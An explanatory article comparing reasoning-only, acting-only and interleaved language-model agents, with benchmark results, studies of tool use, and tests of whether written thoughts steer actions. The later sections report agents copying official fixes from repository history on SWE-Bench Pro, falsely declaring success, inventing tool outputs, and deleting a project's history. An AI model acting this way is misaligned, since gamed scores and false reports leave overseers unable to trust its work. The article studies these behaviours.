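# Reasoning-only, acting-only and interleaved language-model agents compared on interpretability, error recovery and cost

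## What are reasoning-only, acting-only and interleaved agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out and returns the results to the model, repeating until the task ends. Three designs differ in whether the model writes out reasoning, takes actions, or does both. In the reasoning-only design, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, without using tools. The standard method is chain-of-thought prompting. In the acting-only design, the model issues actions, such as searches or commands, and writes no reasoning between them. The interleaved design alternates between reasoning and actions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it under the name *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting, and built the other two designs as baselines. A reasoning-only system is not strictly an agent, because it takes no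 actions, but it shows what written reasoning achieves by itself.

The designs differ on three criteria. Interpretability is how well a reader can tell from the record of a run why the agent acted as it did. Error recovery is the agent's ability to notice that something has gone wrong, such as a failed search or a false assumption, and still complete the task. Cost is the text, money and time that an attempt uses, and how fast each grows with the number of steps. Success rates affect all three criteria. For example, a cheap run that fails may need a second attempt.

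### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a probabilistic model of text, in the definition that Princeton NLP's *Language Agents* (2026), a university lecture, gives its students. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit in which models read and write, often a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole passage x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

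P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. This is why written reasoning can change the answer.

A model's context is all the text it receives in one call, including the instructions, the user's question, any worked examples and the record of the run so far. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change during a run, so anything the agent has found out since the start must be in the context or in a file that a tool can fetch.

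A language model by itself only produces text. It can act through a surrounding program: when its output contains a request in an agreed form, such as search[Apple Remote], the program performs the search and adds the result to the context. The request is a tool call, the most common kind of action, and the result is an observation. A step is one call to the model, the action it produces and the observation that follows. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. The attempt ends when the model issues a special action that submits an answer, or when it reaches a limit, which Yao and colleagues set at seven steps per question in one of their tests.

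The loop is simple to implement. *The Art of Prompt Design*, documentation for the Guidance programming library, builds an interleaved agent with three tools: a square root, a logarithm and a lookup in a table of people's ages. A short function puts the question and the tool names into the context. On each pass, the model writes one line of thought. The function stops looping if that line contains the words "final answer" or if it is the tenth pass. Otherwise, the library restricts the model's choice of tool to the listed names, so it cannot call a tool that does not exist.

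The Princeton lecture sorts the designs by which of three abilities of modern language models they use: reading language well, producing structured output such as code or actions, and producing useful intermediate text such as reasoning in ordinary sentences. Chain-of-thought prompting uses reading and reasoning. Earlier acting systems used reading and structured output. In one of them, SayCan, a language model chose among a robot's physical skills. ReAct uses all three abilities.

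### What a thought is, formally

Yao and colleagues describe an agent in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions by their consequences. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. Its context is the history up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

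A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. In a language-model agent, the model supplies the policy, so the probability of the action search[Apple Remote] is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell it.

ReAct makes one change to this scheme. It enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action taken from L is a thought. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment responds, and the context gains both the action and a new observation. When the agent produces a thought âₜ, the environment does not respond, and the new context is simply the old one with the thought attached:

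cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought changes the context and leaves the world alone. Yao and Cao (2022), in *ReAct*, a blog post that presents the paper to a general audience, describe the purpose of that change as supporting later reasoning and acting. (In this notation a thought takes up a unit of time t by itself, so one step of an agent that thinks and then acts covers two values of t.)

In this notation, an acting-only agent chooses from A, an interleaved agent chooses from A ∪ L, and a reasoning-only system chooses from L plus the single act of giving an answer.

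Why should a move with no external effect help? An acting-only agent has to get from the context to the right action in one jump, with only the computation that the model performs while producing the action's own tokens. Yao and colleagues point out that a policy is hard to learn when this mapping is "highly implicit and requires extensive computation". A thought breaks the jump in two. If ℓ stands for a thought, the interleaved agent reaches an action a with probability

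Σ π(ℓ | c) · π(a | c, ℓ)

where the sum runs over all the thoughts the model might write. The bet is that each factor is easy where the direct jump is hard: the model first writes down what the observations imply, and then acts on a context in which the implication is explicit.

The formula does not guarantee that the second factor depends on ℓ. A model could write a thought and then take the action it would have taken anyway, and the run would still count as interleaved. Much of what people hope to learn from an agent's record depends on how often that happens, which only experiments can measure.

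A drawback of the enlarged set is that L is unlimited, so an agent would have to search an enormous space to discover useful thoughts by trial and error. Yao and colleagues therefore started from a large model that had already learned the patterns of ordinary language, and they did not use reinforcement learning in their experiments.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish their "thoughts" from the text that Inner Monologue, an earlier robot system by Huang and colleagues, placed between actions. In their account, that text only described the state of the environment and what remained for the robot to do. Their own thoughts have a wider range of uses, such as splitting a goal into parts, bringing in common knowledge, pulling the relevant sentence out of an observation, keeping track of progress, or changing the plan after a surprise, so by this standard a status report between two tool calls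 is a poor example of reasoning.

### One question through all three designs

Yao and colleagues illustrate the designs with a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The question, paraphrased, is what device other than the Apple Remote can control the program that Apple originally designed the remote to work with. Answering it requires identifying the program, which is Front Row, a media player for Apple computers, and then finding what else controls Front Row. *ALR²* (2024), a paper on answering questions from long documents, reprints the question with the dataset's supporting passages and its correct answer, the keyboard function keys.

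The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and taught it the format only through examples, with no further training for this test. For HotpotQA, they took six questions from the training set and wrote out a full solution to each by hand, with thoughts, actions and observations. They put these solutions in the context before the new question, and the model continued the pattern. They made the baselines by deleting parts of the same six solutions. Removing the thoughts gave acting-only examples, removing the actions and observations gave chain-of-thought examples, and removing all three left only questions and answers, a fourth condition called standard prompting. Since the model and the example questions stay the same, any difference in results comes from the format.

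The model had three actions for consulting Wikipedia. Search returns the first five sentences of the page with a given name or, if there is no such page, up to five similar names. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the find function in a web browser. Finish submits the answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are much weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time, but chose them to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to retrieve through explicit reasoning. That is a reasonable choice for studying reasoning, though it also favours agents that reason as well as act, because a better search engine would reduce the need for reasoning.

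With standard prompting the model answers "iPod" and gives no grounds.

The reasoning-only run starts with the claim that Apple originally designed the remote to work with Apple TV. The next claim is that an iPhone, an iPad or an iPod Touch can control Apple TV, and the final answer is those three devices. The first claim is invented. It is plausible because the Apple Remote does work with Apple TV, but the question is about the program Apple originally made it for. The second claim is sound and the answer follows from the two together, so the false first claim alone makes the answer wrong. Nothing later in the run can expose the error, because no outside text enters the context.

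The other two runs issue the same three searches and receive the same results. They part only at the last action.

| Step | Thought (interleaved run only) | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the program that the remote was for | Search "Apple Remote" | A remote control from 2005, originally for the Front Row media program |
| 2 | The program is Front Row; find out what else controls it | Search "Front Row" | No such page; similar names include "Front Row (software)" |
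| 3 | That page does not exist; try the software page | Search "Front Row (software)" | A discontinued media program, controlled by an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys |
| 4 | The remote or the function keys control it, so the answer is the function keys | Acting-only: finish with "yes". Interleaved: finish with "keyboard function keys" | None |

The acting-only run gathers the right pages and then answers "yes", a reply that would suit some other HotpotQA questions but makes no sense here. The *ReAct* project page, where the researchers comment on the example, attributes the failure to the lack of reasoning: the run could not put the answer together although it had the same actions and observations as the interleaved one. The contexts just before the final action make the difference plain. With q for the question and ℓ for a thought, they are:

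Acting-only: (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃)

Interleaved: (q, ℓ₁, a₁, o₁, ℓ₂, a₂, o₂, ℓ₃, a₃, o₃, ℓ₄)

While writing the few tokens of its answer, the acting-only model has to keep track of the question, find the relevant sentence in the last observation, rule out the Apple Remote because the question excludes it, and give what is left. In the interleaved run, the model has already done this in its fourth thought, so its final action only copies the last words of that thought.

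In the interleaved run, the first thought sets out a plan, the second and fourth extract facts from observations, and the third responds to the failed search. The acting-only run recovered from the same failed search without generating any thoughts. It received the same list of similar names and chose the same page. In this example, thoughts helped the agent compose the answer but made no difference to its recovery from the failed search.

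It is also a single question that the method's inventors chose to explain the method, so it isn't evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs. A model can still invent things when it has text from outside. In *ALR²*, a different model was given the source documents and told to write out the relevant facts before answering the same question. It correctly identified Front Row. It then wrote, as a second fact, that a newer device called the Siri Remote also works with the program, and answered "Siri Remote". That second fact is not in the supporting passages.

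An interleaved agent need not write a thought at every step. For question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before each action. They also tested the design in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a task may involve more than 50 locations and take a skilled player more than 50 moves. Their hand-written examples for the game contain only occasional thoughts, and the model decides when to write one. In the run they print, the model has to put a pepper shaker on a drawer. It first lists where a pepper shaker is likely to be, then visits several of those places without comment, and writes its next thought when it finds a shaker.

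### From example prompts to trained behaviour

The agents of 2022 got their format from the prompt. PaLM produced commands such as search[…] because the examples above the question contained them, not because it had been trained to use them. The surrounding program then found the command in the model's text and ran it. Yao and colleagues identified the main weakness of this approach, which is that a complex task with many possible actions needs more demonstrations than the context can hold. As a first step beyond prompting, they trained two smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce 3,000 interleaved trajectories that had ended in correct answers.

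From 2023 onwards, model providers replaced the examples by training their models to produce tool calls as structured output. A developer in 2026 describes each tool with a name, a short explanation and a list of the arguments it accepts. The model returns a call as a data structure with matching fields, which the surrounding program can check before it runs anything. The model can call a tool without having seen a worked example of it.

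Developers now also train reasoning models to write extended reasoning before each answer or action, without being prompted to do so. Given tools, such a model reasons, makes a call, reads the result and reasons again. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer reporting on its M2 series of models, says current agent work can involve "hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps". To create programming tasks for training, the company collects changes that people have made to public software projects and builds a working copy of the software for each. When training on a bug fix, it lets the model act as an agent in an isolated copy, then runs tests on the result. Tests that failed before the fix should now pass, and those that passed before should still pass, which guards against new bugs. The test results determine the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of trajectory that earn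 it more likely. The model can therefore practise on large numbers of tasks that a computer can check, whereas Yao and colleagues wrote six solutions by hand.

The acting-only design has no exact modern equivalent. The closest is a setting, offered by many providers, that turns off a model's reasoning so that it goes straight from each observation to the next call. Often the setting also has several levels of reasoning effort between none and the maximum. The modern equivalent of the reasoning-only design is a reasoning model without tools.

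The structure has stayed almost the same since 2022. The Princeton NLP lecture still teaches the loop as thought, action, observation, repeat, with a tool call as the typical action. A thought still has no effect outside the context, and an observation still comes from outside the model. Yao and colleagues claimed, as one advantage for interpretability, that a reader of the record can distinguish what came from the model from what came from the environment. That advantage depends only on this separation, so it holds for both trained and prompted agents as long as their thoughts are available to read.

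Their other claim, that a reader can inspect the thoughts to understand why the agent made its decisions, is less safe to apply to later models. In 2022 people wrote the example thoughts, and the model imitated a person explaining each move. A reward based on software tests scores only the finished code, regardless of whether the thoughts explain it truthfully or mislead. The thoughts of a model trained this way may still be informative, but the method no longer ensures that they resemble human explanations.

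In the formula cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), each thought stays in the context, but some current systems drop earlier thoughts as the run proceeds.

Acting-only and interleaved agents are also no longer clearly distinct. Yao and colleagues removed only the thoughts from their examples. A 2026 model with reasoning turned off has still been through training of the kind MiniMax describes, and may retain some of what it learned while reasoning. It can also reason elsewhere, such as in ordinary text before a call, in comments inside the code it submits, or in a list of remaining tasks in a file. Formally, A now contains much of L. The three Wikipedia commands left almost no room for reasoning inside an action, whereas a tool that runs arbitrary code leaves ample room. Comparing a current model with reasoning on and off therefore measures the effect of removing one channel for reasoning, and may understate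 what an agent would lose if it had none.

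## Which design completes more tasks?

In the 2022 experiments that introduced the three designs, interleaved agents completed more tasks than acting-only agents on all four tests. Yao and colleagues tested reasoning alone on only two, because a model without actions cannot play a game or shop. On one of those two, reasoning alone beat both kinds of agent. With current models, written reasoning still helps more often than it hurts, but the gain ranges from nothing to several times as many completed tasks, and on some tasks reasoning lowers the score.

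### The 2022 comparison

All conditions used PaLM-540B and the same example trajectories, except for the parts deleted in each condition. Two of the tests, HotpotQA and FEVER, require knowledge. In HotpotQA, an answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In FEVER, the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or lacks the information to settle it.

The other two tests require long runs of actions. ALFWorld, the household text game, has 134 test games. In WebShop, the agent shops on a simulated site with 1.18 million real products. It receives an instruction, such as to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and succeeds only if its purchase meets every requirement.

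| Test and measure | No reasoning, no actions | Reasoning-only | Acting-only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER, accuracy (%) | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld, success with the best prompt (%) | – | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop, success (%) | – | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

On the two knowledge tests, the designs score within five points of each other. On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia lowered scores. The acting-only agent got fewer questions right than the same model answering directly, without reasoning steps or Wikipedia. Adding thoughts raised the agent's score by 1.7 points, still below the score for reasoning alone.

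This is partly because PaLM could already answer 28.7% of the questions without any help, so retrieval had less to add. The deliberately weak search tool also limited the agents. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failures by hand and attributed 23% of the interleaved agent's failures to useless search results. They also argue that the fixed order of thought, action and observation gave the model less freedom to build an argument than plain reasoning did. The interleaved agent did better than plain reasoning on FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail, which the model has to check against the text. The best scores on both tests came from combining the interleaved agent with a vote among reasoning-only answers, so recalled and retrieved information partly complemented each other.

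The gaps were much larger on the long tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote six prompts for each type of ALFWorld chore, varying which examples they included and in what order. Interleaved agents completed 57% of tasks on average, and even their worst prompt (48%) beat the best acting-only prompt (45%). Without thoughts, the agents failed to split a goal into parts or lost track of what had already happened. The content of the thoughts also mattered, as the best score fell from 71% to 53% when the researchers replaced them with status reports in the style of Inner Monologue, the earlier robot system.

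The results by type of chore suggest a narrower gap than the overall rates of 45% and 71%. The acting-only rates for the six types average 64%, which is hard to reconcile with 45% overall. They probably record the best of the six prompts for each type separately. If so, an acting-only agent with a well-chosen prompt for each chore comes within about 11 points of the interleaved agent, whose rates average 75%. Thinking helped most when the agent had to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it somewhere (96% against 74% for heating). It helped little with moving one object (92% against 88%) and not at all with moving two (41% each).

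On WebShop, an interleaved agent prompted with one worked example that included thoughts had a success rate ten percentage points higher than an acting-only agent given the same example without them. The acting-only agent matched a system trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, well ahead of both agents.

All these figures come from a very large model. When two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, were prompted with examples on HotpotQA, the interleaved design did worst of the four conditions. A small model struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from six examples. After training on 3,000 successful trajectories, the interleaved design did best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted 62-billion one, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompted 540-billion one. Training on bare answers or chains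 of thought helped much less. The researchers suggest that this kind of training teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, whereas training on trajectories teaches it how to look facts up. Small models therefore had to be trained on the interleaved format before they benefited from it, so results from prompted models may not hold for trained ones.

### Were the worked examples responsible?

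Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argue that agents succeeded because the two worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, and that the gains had little to do with interleaving or the content of the thoughts. They ran ALFWorld with four newer models and changed only the examples.

Some of their changes affected the thoughts. They moved all the thoughts in each example to the beginning, before any action. They replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, as a placebo. They also inserted failed actions into the examples, without advice on what to do next. Other changes affected how closely the examples resembled the task. They replaced object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or took one or both examples from a different type of chore.

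| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the beginning | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions, no advice | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One example from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
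| Both examples from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

*Success rates in per cent. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, the other two 60.*

The last row is the strongest evidence for their view. The chores share most of their actions, so an agent that reasoned about the game should have coped with examples from a related chore, but none did. They also showed GPT-3.5 Instruct how to put one object somewhere and asked it to put two objects there. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

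The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Placebo thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and seemed to help GPT-4, but they cut the success of Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four at standard ReAct, almost in half. Moving the thoughts to the beginning helped three of the models, which is evidence against interleaving but not for acting without thought, because the reasoning was still there. Yao and colleagues had deleted the thoughts and left everything else in place. None of these variations does that, so the experiment does not test the acting-only design directly.

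The models were also bad at using their own thoughts. Immediately after writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80% of the time. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much thoughts help a model that can act on them. The samples are small too, and with 60 games, the margin of error on a single success rate is about 13 percentage points either way.

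In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with and without worked examples. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% without examples and Llama 3.1 70B from 84% to 11%, so most of these ordinary models' success did depend on the examples. Reasoning models depended on them much less. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84% to 64%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89% to 71%. On HotpotQA, the examples made little difference for any model. Some of the drop on ALFWorld may come from the game's fixed command wording, which an agent without examples has to work out for itself.

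The objection therefore doesn't literally apply to most agents of 2026, which are given no worked examples. A similar objection applies to training, since a benchmark may resemble a model's practice tasks as closely as Yao and colleagues' examples resembled their test games. A reader would need to know what the model had practised on to tell whether it earned a high score by reasoning through new tasks or by following a familiar pattern.

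### Removing the written thoughts from newer models

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the 2022 comparison directly. Their framework, LaRMA, runs an agent in the original ReAct form and again with instructions to act without writing thoughts. They tried two ordinary models and two reasoning models on 55 items from each of three tests.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
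| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning model) | 89.1 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent, with thoughts → without.*

Agents did better acting without thoughts in seven of the twelve comparisons. As in 2022, thoughts helped the two ordinary models keep track of a long chore in ALFWorld. In WebShop, however, both models bought the right product more often without thoughts, contrary to the 2022 result. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the structured choices in the shopping task, which call for little deliberation.

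These results are weak evidence because the samples are small. Each of the 55 items is worth 1.8 points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large gain on WebShop is a difference of nine purchases, and most of the other changes are between one and seven items. Two equally good agents can easily differ by four or five items by chance.

The reasoning models already reason before they answer, so telling them to skip ReAct's thoughts removes only a second layer of reasoning. That extra layer seems to have hindered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose on all three tests without it, by 17 items in total. DeepSeek-R1's score fell slightly on every test, by eight items in total. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but their opposite results are a reason to test the effect of ReAct prompts before adding them to a reasoning model.

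### Knowing that a tool is needed

An agent can fail a task because it does not recognise that it needs a tool, or because it recognises the need but does not make the right call. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *From Knowing to Acting*. They built 1,076 tasks and tested 18 models on them without worked examples. Some tasks need outside tools, for instance to fetch live data. Some, such as translation and summarising, need none, and others combine both kinds.

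Each model faced every task twice. The first time, it could not act and had to name the tools that the task required. The second time, it worked freely. If X is the set of tools that the model named or used and T the set that the task required, its score is the overlap between them:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

with J = 1 when both sets are empty. On tasks that need no tools, T is empty, so a model scores 1 if it names or calls nothing and 0 otherwise.

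Reasoning could help a great deal on tasks that required tools. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 64% of these tasks in its version without reasoning and 98% in its version with reasoning. The difference was almost entirely in how the model used the tools. The version without reasoning named the right tools but failed to use them correctly on 44% of the tasks, compared with 4% for the version with reasoning. Two other models that Li and colleagues tested with and without reasoning had little room to improve, since both completed more than 93% of these tasks without it.

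On tasks that needed no tools, reasoning improved the models' judgement without making them more restrained.

| Model | Recognises that no tool is needed | Calls no tool | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 45 | 23 → 14 | 88 → 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 → 25 | 45 → 19 | 90 → 93 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39 → 40 | 22 → 22 | 85 → 85 |

*Per cent of tasks, without reasoning → with reasoning.*

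With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B became better at recognising when they could do without tools, yet called tools more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool but called one anyway on 42% of these tasks, up from 23%. GPT-5, which Li and colleagues tested only as a reasoning model, made needless calls least often, but still called a tool on about four in ten of the tasks where it needed none. The last column shows that the needless calls did little harm to the answers. They matter mainly because they waste time and money, and because they suggest that a correct judgement does not reliably determine what the agent does.

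### Current models with reasoning on and off

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 200 tool-use tasks, three times each, with reasoning on and off. Each task has rules, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required order for them, and a program rejects any step that breaks a rule. Reasoning raised the share of tasks completed without violations for seven of the nine models. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro gained the most, rising from 10.0% to 14.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 18.2%, up from 16.0% without reasoning.

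Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with reasoning on. Ye and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. The models sometimes rewrote values specified in the prompt, and changed correct settings while fixing a mistake.

Older results are more mixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large evaluation of agents, raised the reasoning effort of four models across a range of benchmarks, and accuracy did not improve in 21 of 36 comparisons. But scores can also stay flat because a test is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels. One task had seemed to leave room for improvement, with a score of 29 out of 31, until the researchers traced the two missing points to faults in their own checker.

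How much reasoning helps also depends on the surrounding software. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tests one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three coding harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop and supply its tools. In mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately simple, switching reasoning off cut successful runs from 28 to 18 out of 90 and reduced the number of steps. In Claude Code and OpenCode, the success rate stayed about level but the agent took more steps, with the median rising from 103.5 to 126 in Claude Code and from 56 to 78.5 in OpenCode. A plausible explanation is that an agent with enough tools and guidance can make up for missing reasoning by trying more things. This does not hold for every model, since a second one, HY4-Preview, dropped from 23 to 18 successes out of 45 in Claude Code when reasoning was off.

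Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, also found that an agent can make up for less reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 with reasoning on low. Across eight current models tested at several effort levels, those using more effort usually, but not always, solved more tasks. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

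In one lost task, with a different model, the run at maximum effort did more checking than the run at lower effort, but it also rewrote a software project's history and so deleted a record it should have kept. Such losses do not prove that extra reasoning does harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals appeared about as often as expected by chance.

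They also found that a higher score does not always mean more problem-solving. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on the original test therefore came from finding and copying the answer more often.

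These comparisons are valid only if the acting-only agent really doesn't reason. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning in their visible output after the user has disabled reasoning, which would make acting-only agents look better than they are. *Think Fast* (2026), which used Terminal-Bench, guarded against this more strictly than most comparisons do. It disabled the reasoning mode, reminded the model at every turn not to reason, and ran a program that looked for stray text outside the tool calls and for comments inside the code. A second model then checked for reasoning hidden in the text that the code prints.

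### What predicts the winner

Which design completes more tasks depends first on whether the model already has the necessary information. If it does, reasoning alone can match or beat an agent, as on HotpotQA, and a weak tool can do more harm than good. If it doesn't, reasoning alone can't supply what is missing. Tools and reasoning also depend on each other.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested the effect of giving extra tools to agents that otherwise operated a computer by looking at the screen. On 309 tasks, the tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model but lowered that of its non-reasoning counterpart. The non-reasoning model never used the spreadsheet tools and wrongly declared success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model. Similarly, the acting-only agent of 2022 did worse with Wikipedia than without it.

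Reasoning helps more when later steps depend on earlier ones. Across Ye and colleagues' nine models, it raised violation-free success by an average of 0.3 points on tasks that need one inference step and 3.1 points on tasks that need a chain of them. The effect is much larger when the situation changes as the agent acts. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents defuse a simulated bomb while each agent has only some of the information. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20% of episodes without reasoning, 31% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens and 60% with no cap. On the subset where the bomb changes between actions, success rose from 8% to 50%.

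*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives a similar result for tools that drift during the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 1.25 of five tasks at low effort and 4.90 at high effort. With stable tools, the increase was smaller, from 3.40 to 5.00.

When the right action is fairly obvious, a little reasoning is enough, and a lot can be worse than none. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) had small language models reason for various lengths, then choose one of two to four functions and fill in its arguments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 44% right with no reasoning, 64% with up to 32 tokens of it and 25% with up to 256. Brief reasoning helped because the model used it to name the function. It chose the wrong one in 30.5% of answers without reasoning and in 1.5% with 32 tokens. With 256 tokens, the model went back to making wrong choices, and in 18% of cases it called a function that was not on the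 list. The exact figures will not carry over to current systems, because these models were small and not trained in extended reasoning, and one of the three that Qi tested still did better with long reasoning than with none.

The general pattern recurs in larger models. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in three general-purpose models did not improve overall how well they picked tools from a large collection. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that two reasoning models controlling simulated bodies perceived and planned better when they thought before each move, but became worse at precise movements such as aligning themselves with an object.

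Reasoning can also take the place of an action that the task requires. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that got a calculation wrong by reasoning through it, when the same agent without reasoning had run the code tool and got it right. In another case, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16% on making correct tool calls, compared with 89% for GPT-4o, because it tended to invent the data that a tool would have returned.

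A tight limit on steps makes this worse. In *CLASHarness* (2026), ten models operated a computer with at most 20 steps per task. Higher reasoning effort helped five of them and made no difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in reasoning loops and ran out of steps in 92% of its failed attempts.

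## Does the written thought determine the next action?

The written thought largely determines the next action in experiments that test this directly. When researchers replace a model's thought with a different one, the next action usually follows the replacement, even where the rest of the context contradicts it. The thought's conclusion affects the action more than the facts and rules leading up to it do, but the choice of action can be fixed well before the model writes that conclusion.

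### Three roles a thought can have

Suppose an agent writes "beta.log is unlocked, so I can move it" and then moves the file. The sentence may be a computation the model needed to write out to work out that the move was allowed. It may be a note that doesn't affect this move but that the model uses three steps later. Or it may only describe a move the model would have made anyway.

The record looks the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. Comparing successful runs with failed ones isn't enough either, because a hard task can cause both muddled thoughts and wrong actions. Researchers have to change the thought, hold the rest of the context fixed, and see whether the action changes. In the earlier notation, they compare π(a | c, ℓ) with π(a | c, ℓ′), where ℓ′ is the altered thought. If no alteration changes the action, the thought only describes it. To find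 out whether the thought serves as a note, they keep or delete it after the action and compare the later steps.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also compares two orders of writing, in models that act on what they see. One model reasons before it decides, while the other decides first and explains afterwards, when the explanation can no longer affect the decision.

### The file-lock experiment

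In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task that separates computation from notes. An agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file into an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns. The first observation lists the state of every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file the program chose, but not whether that file is now locked.

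The history always contains enough information to work out whether a file is locked. A file last known to be locked is locked after an even number of flips and unlocked after an odd number. The agent can also use a turn to check a file.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can run with reasoning on or off. They varied whether the model wrote a thought before each command and, separately, how much of its earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Every condition kept the observations and past commands, so removing old thoughts did not remove evidence.

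| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| New thoughts; only old commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| New thoughts; old commands and short replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| New thoughts; old thoughts kept too | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

*Per cent of attempts to move or delete a log or report that broke the rule against touching locked files.*

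In the eight-turn runs, writing new thoughts lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points, even with every old thought deleted. Keeping the old thoughts lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. The thoughts therefore mainly helped the model compute the command that came immediately after them. The agent completed about 75% of the tasks with reasoning and 44% without, so the rate did not fall because the agent did less.

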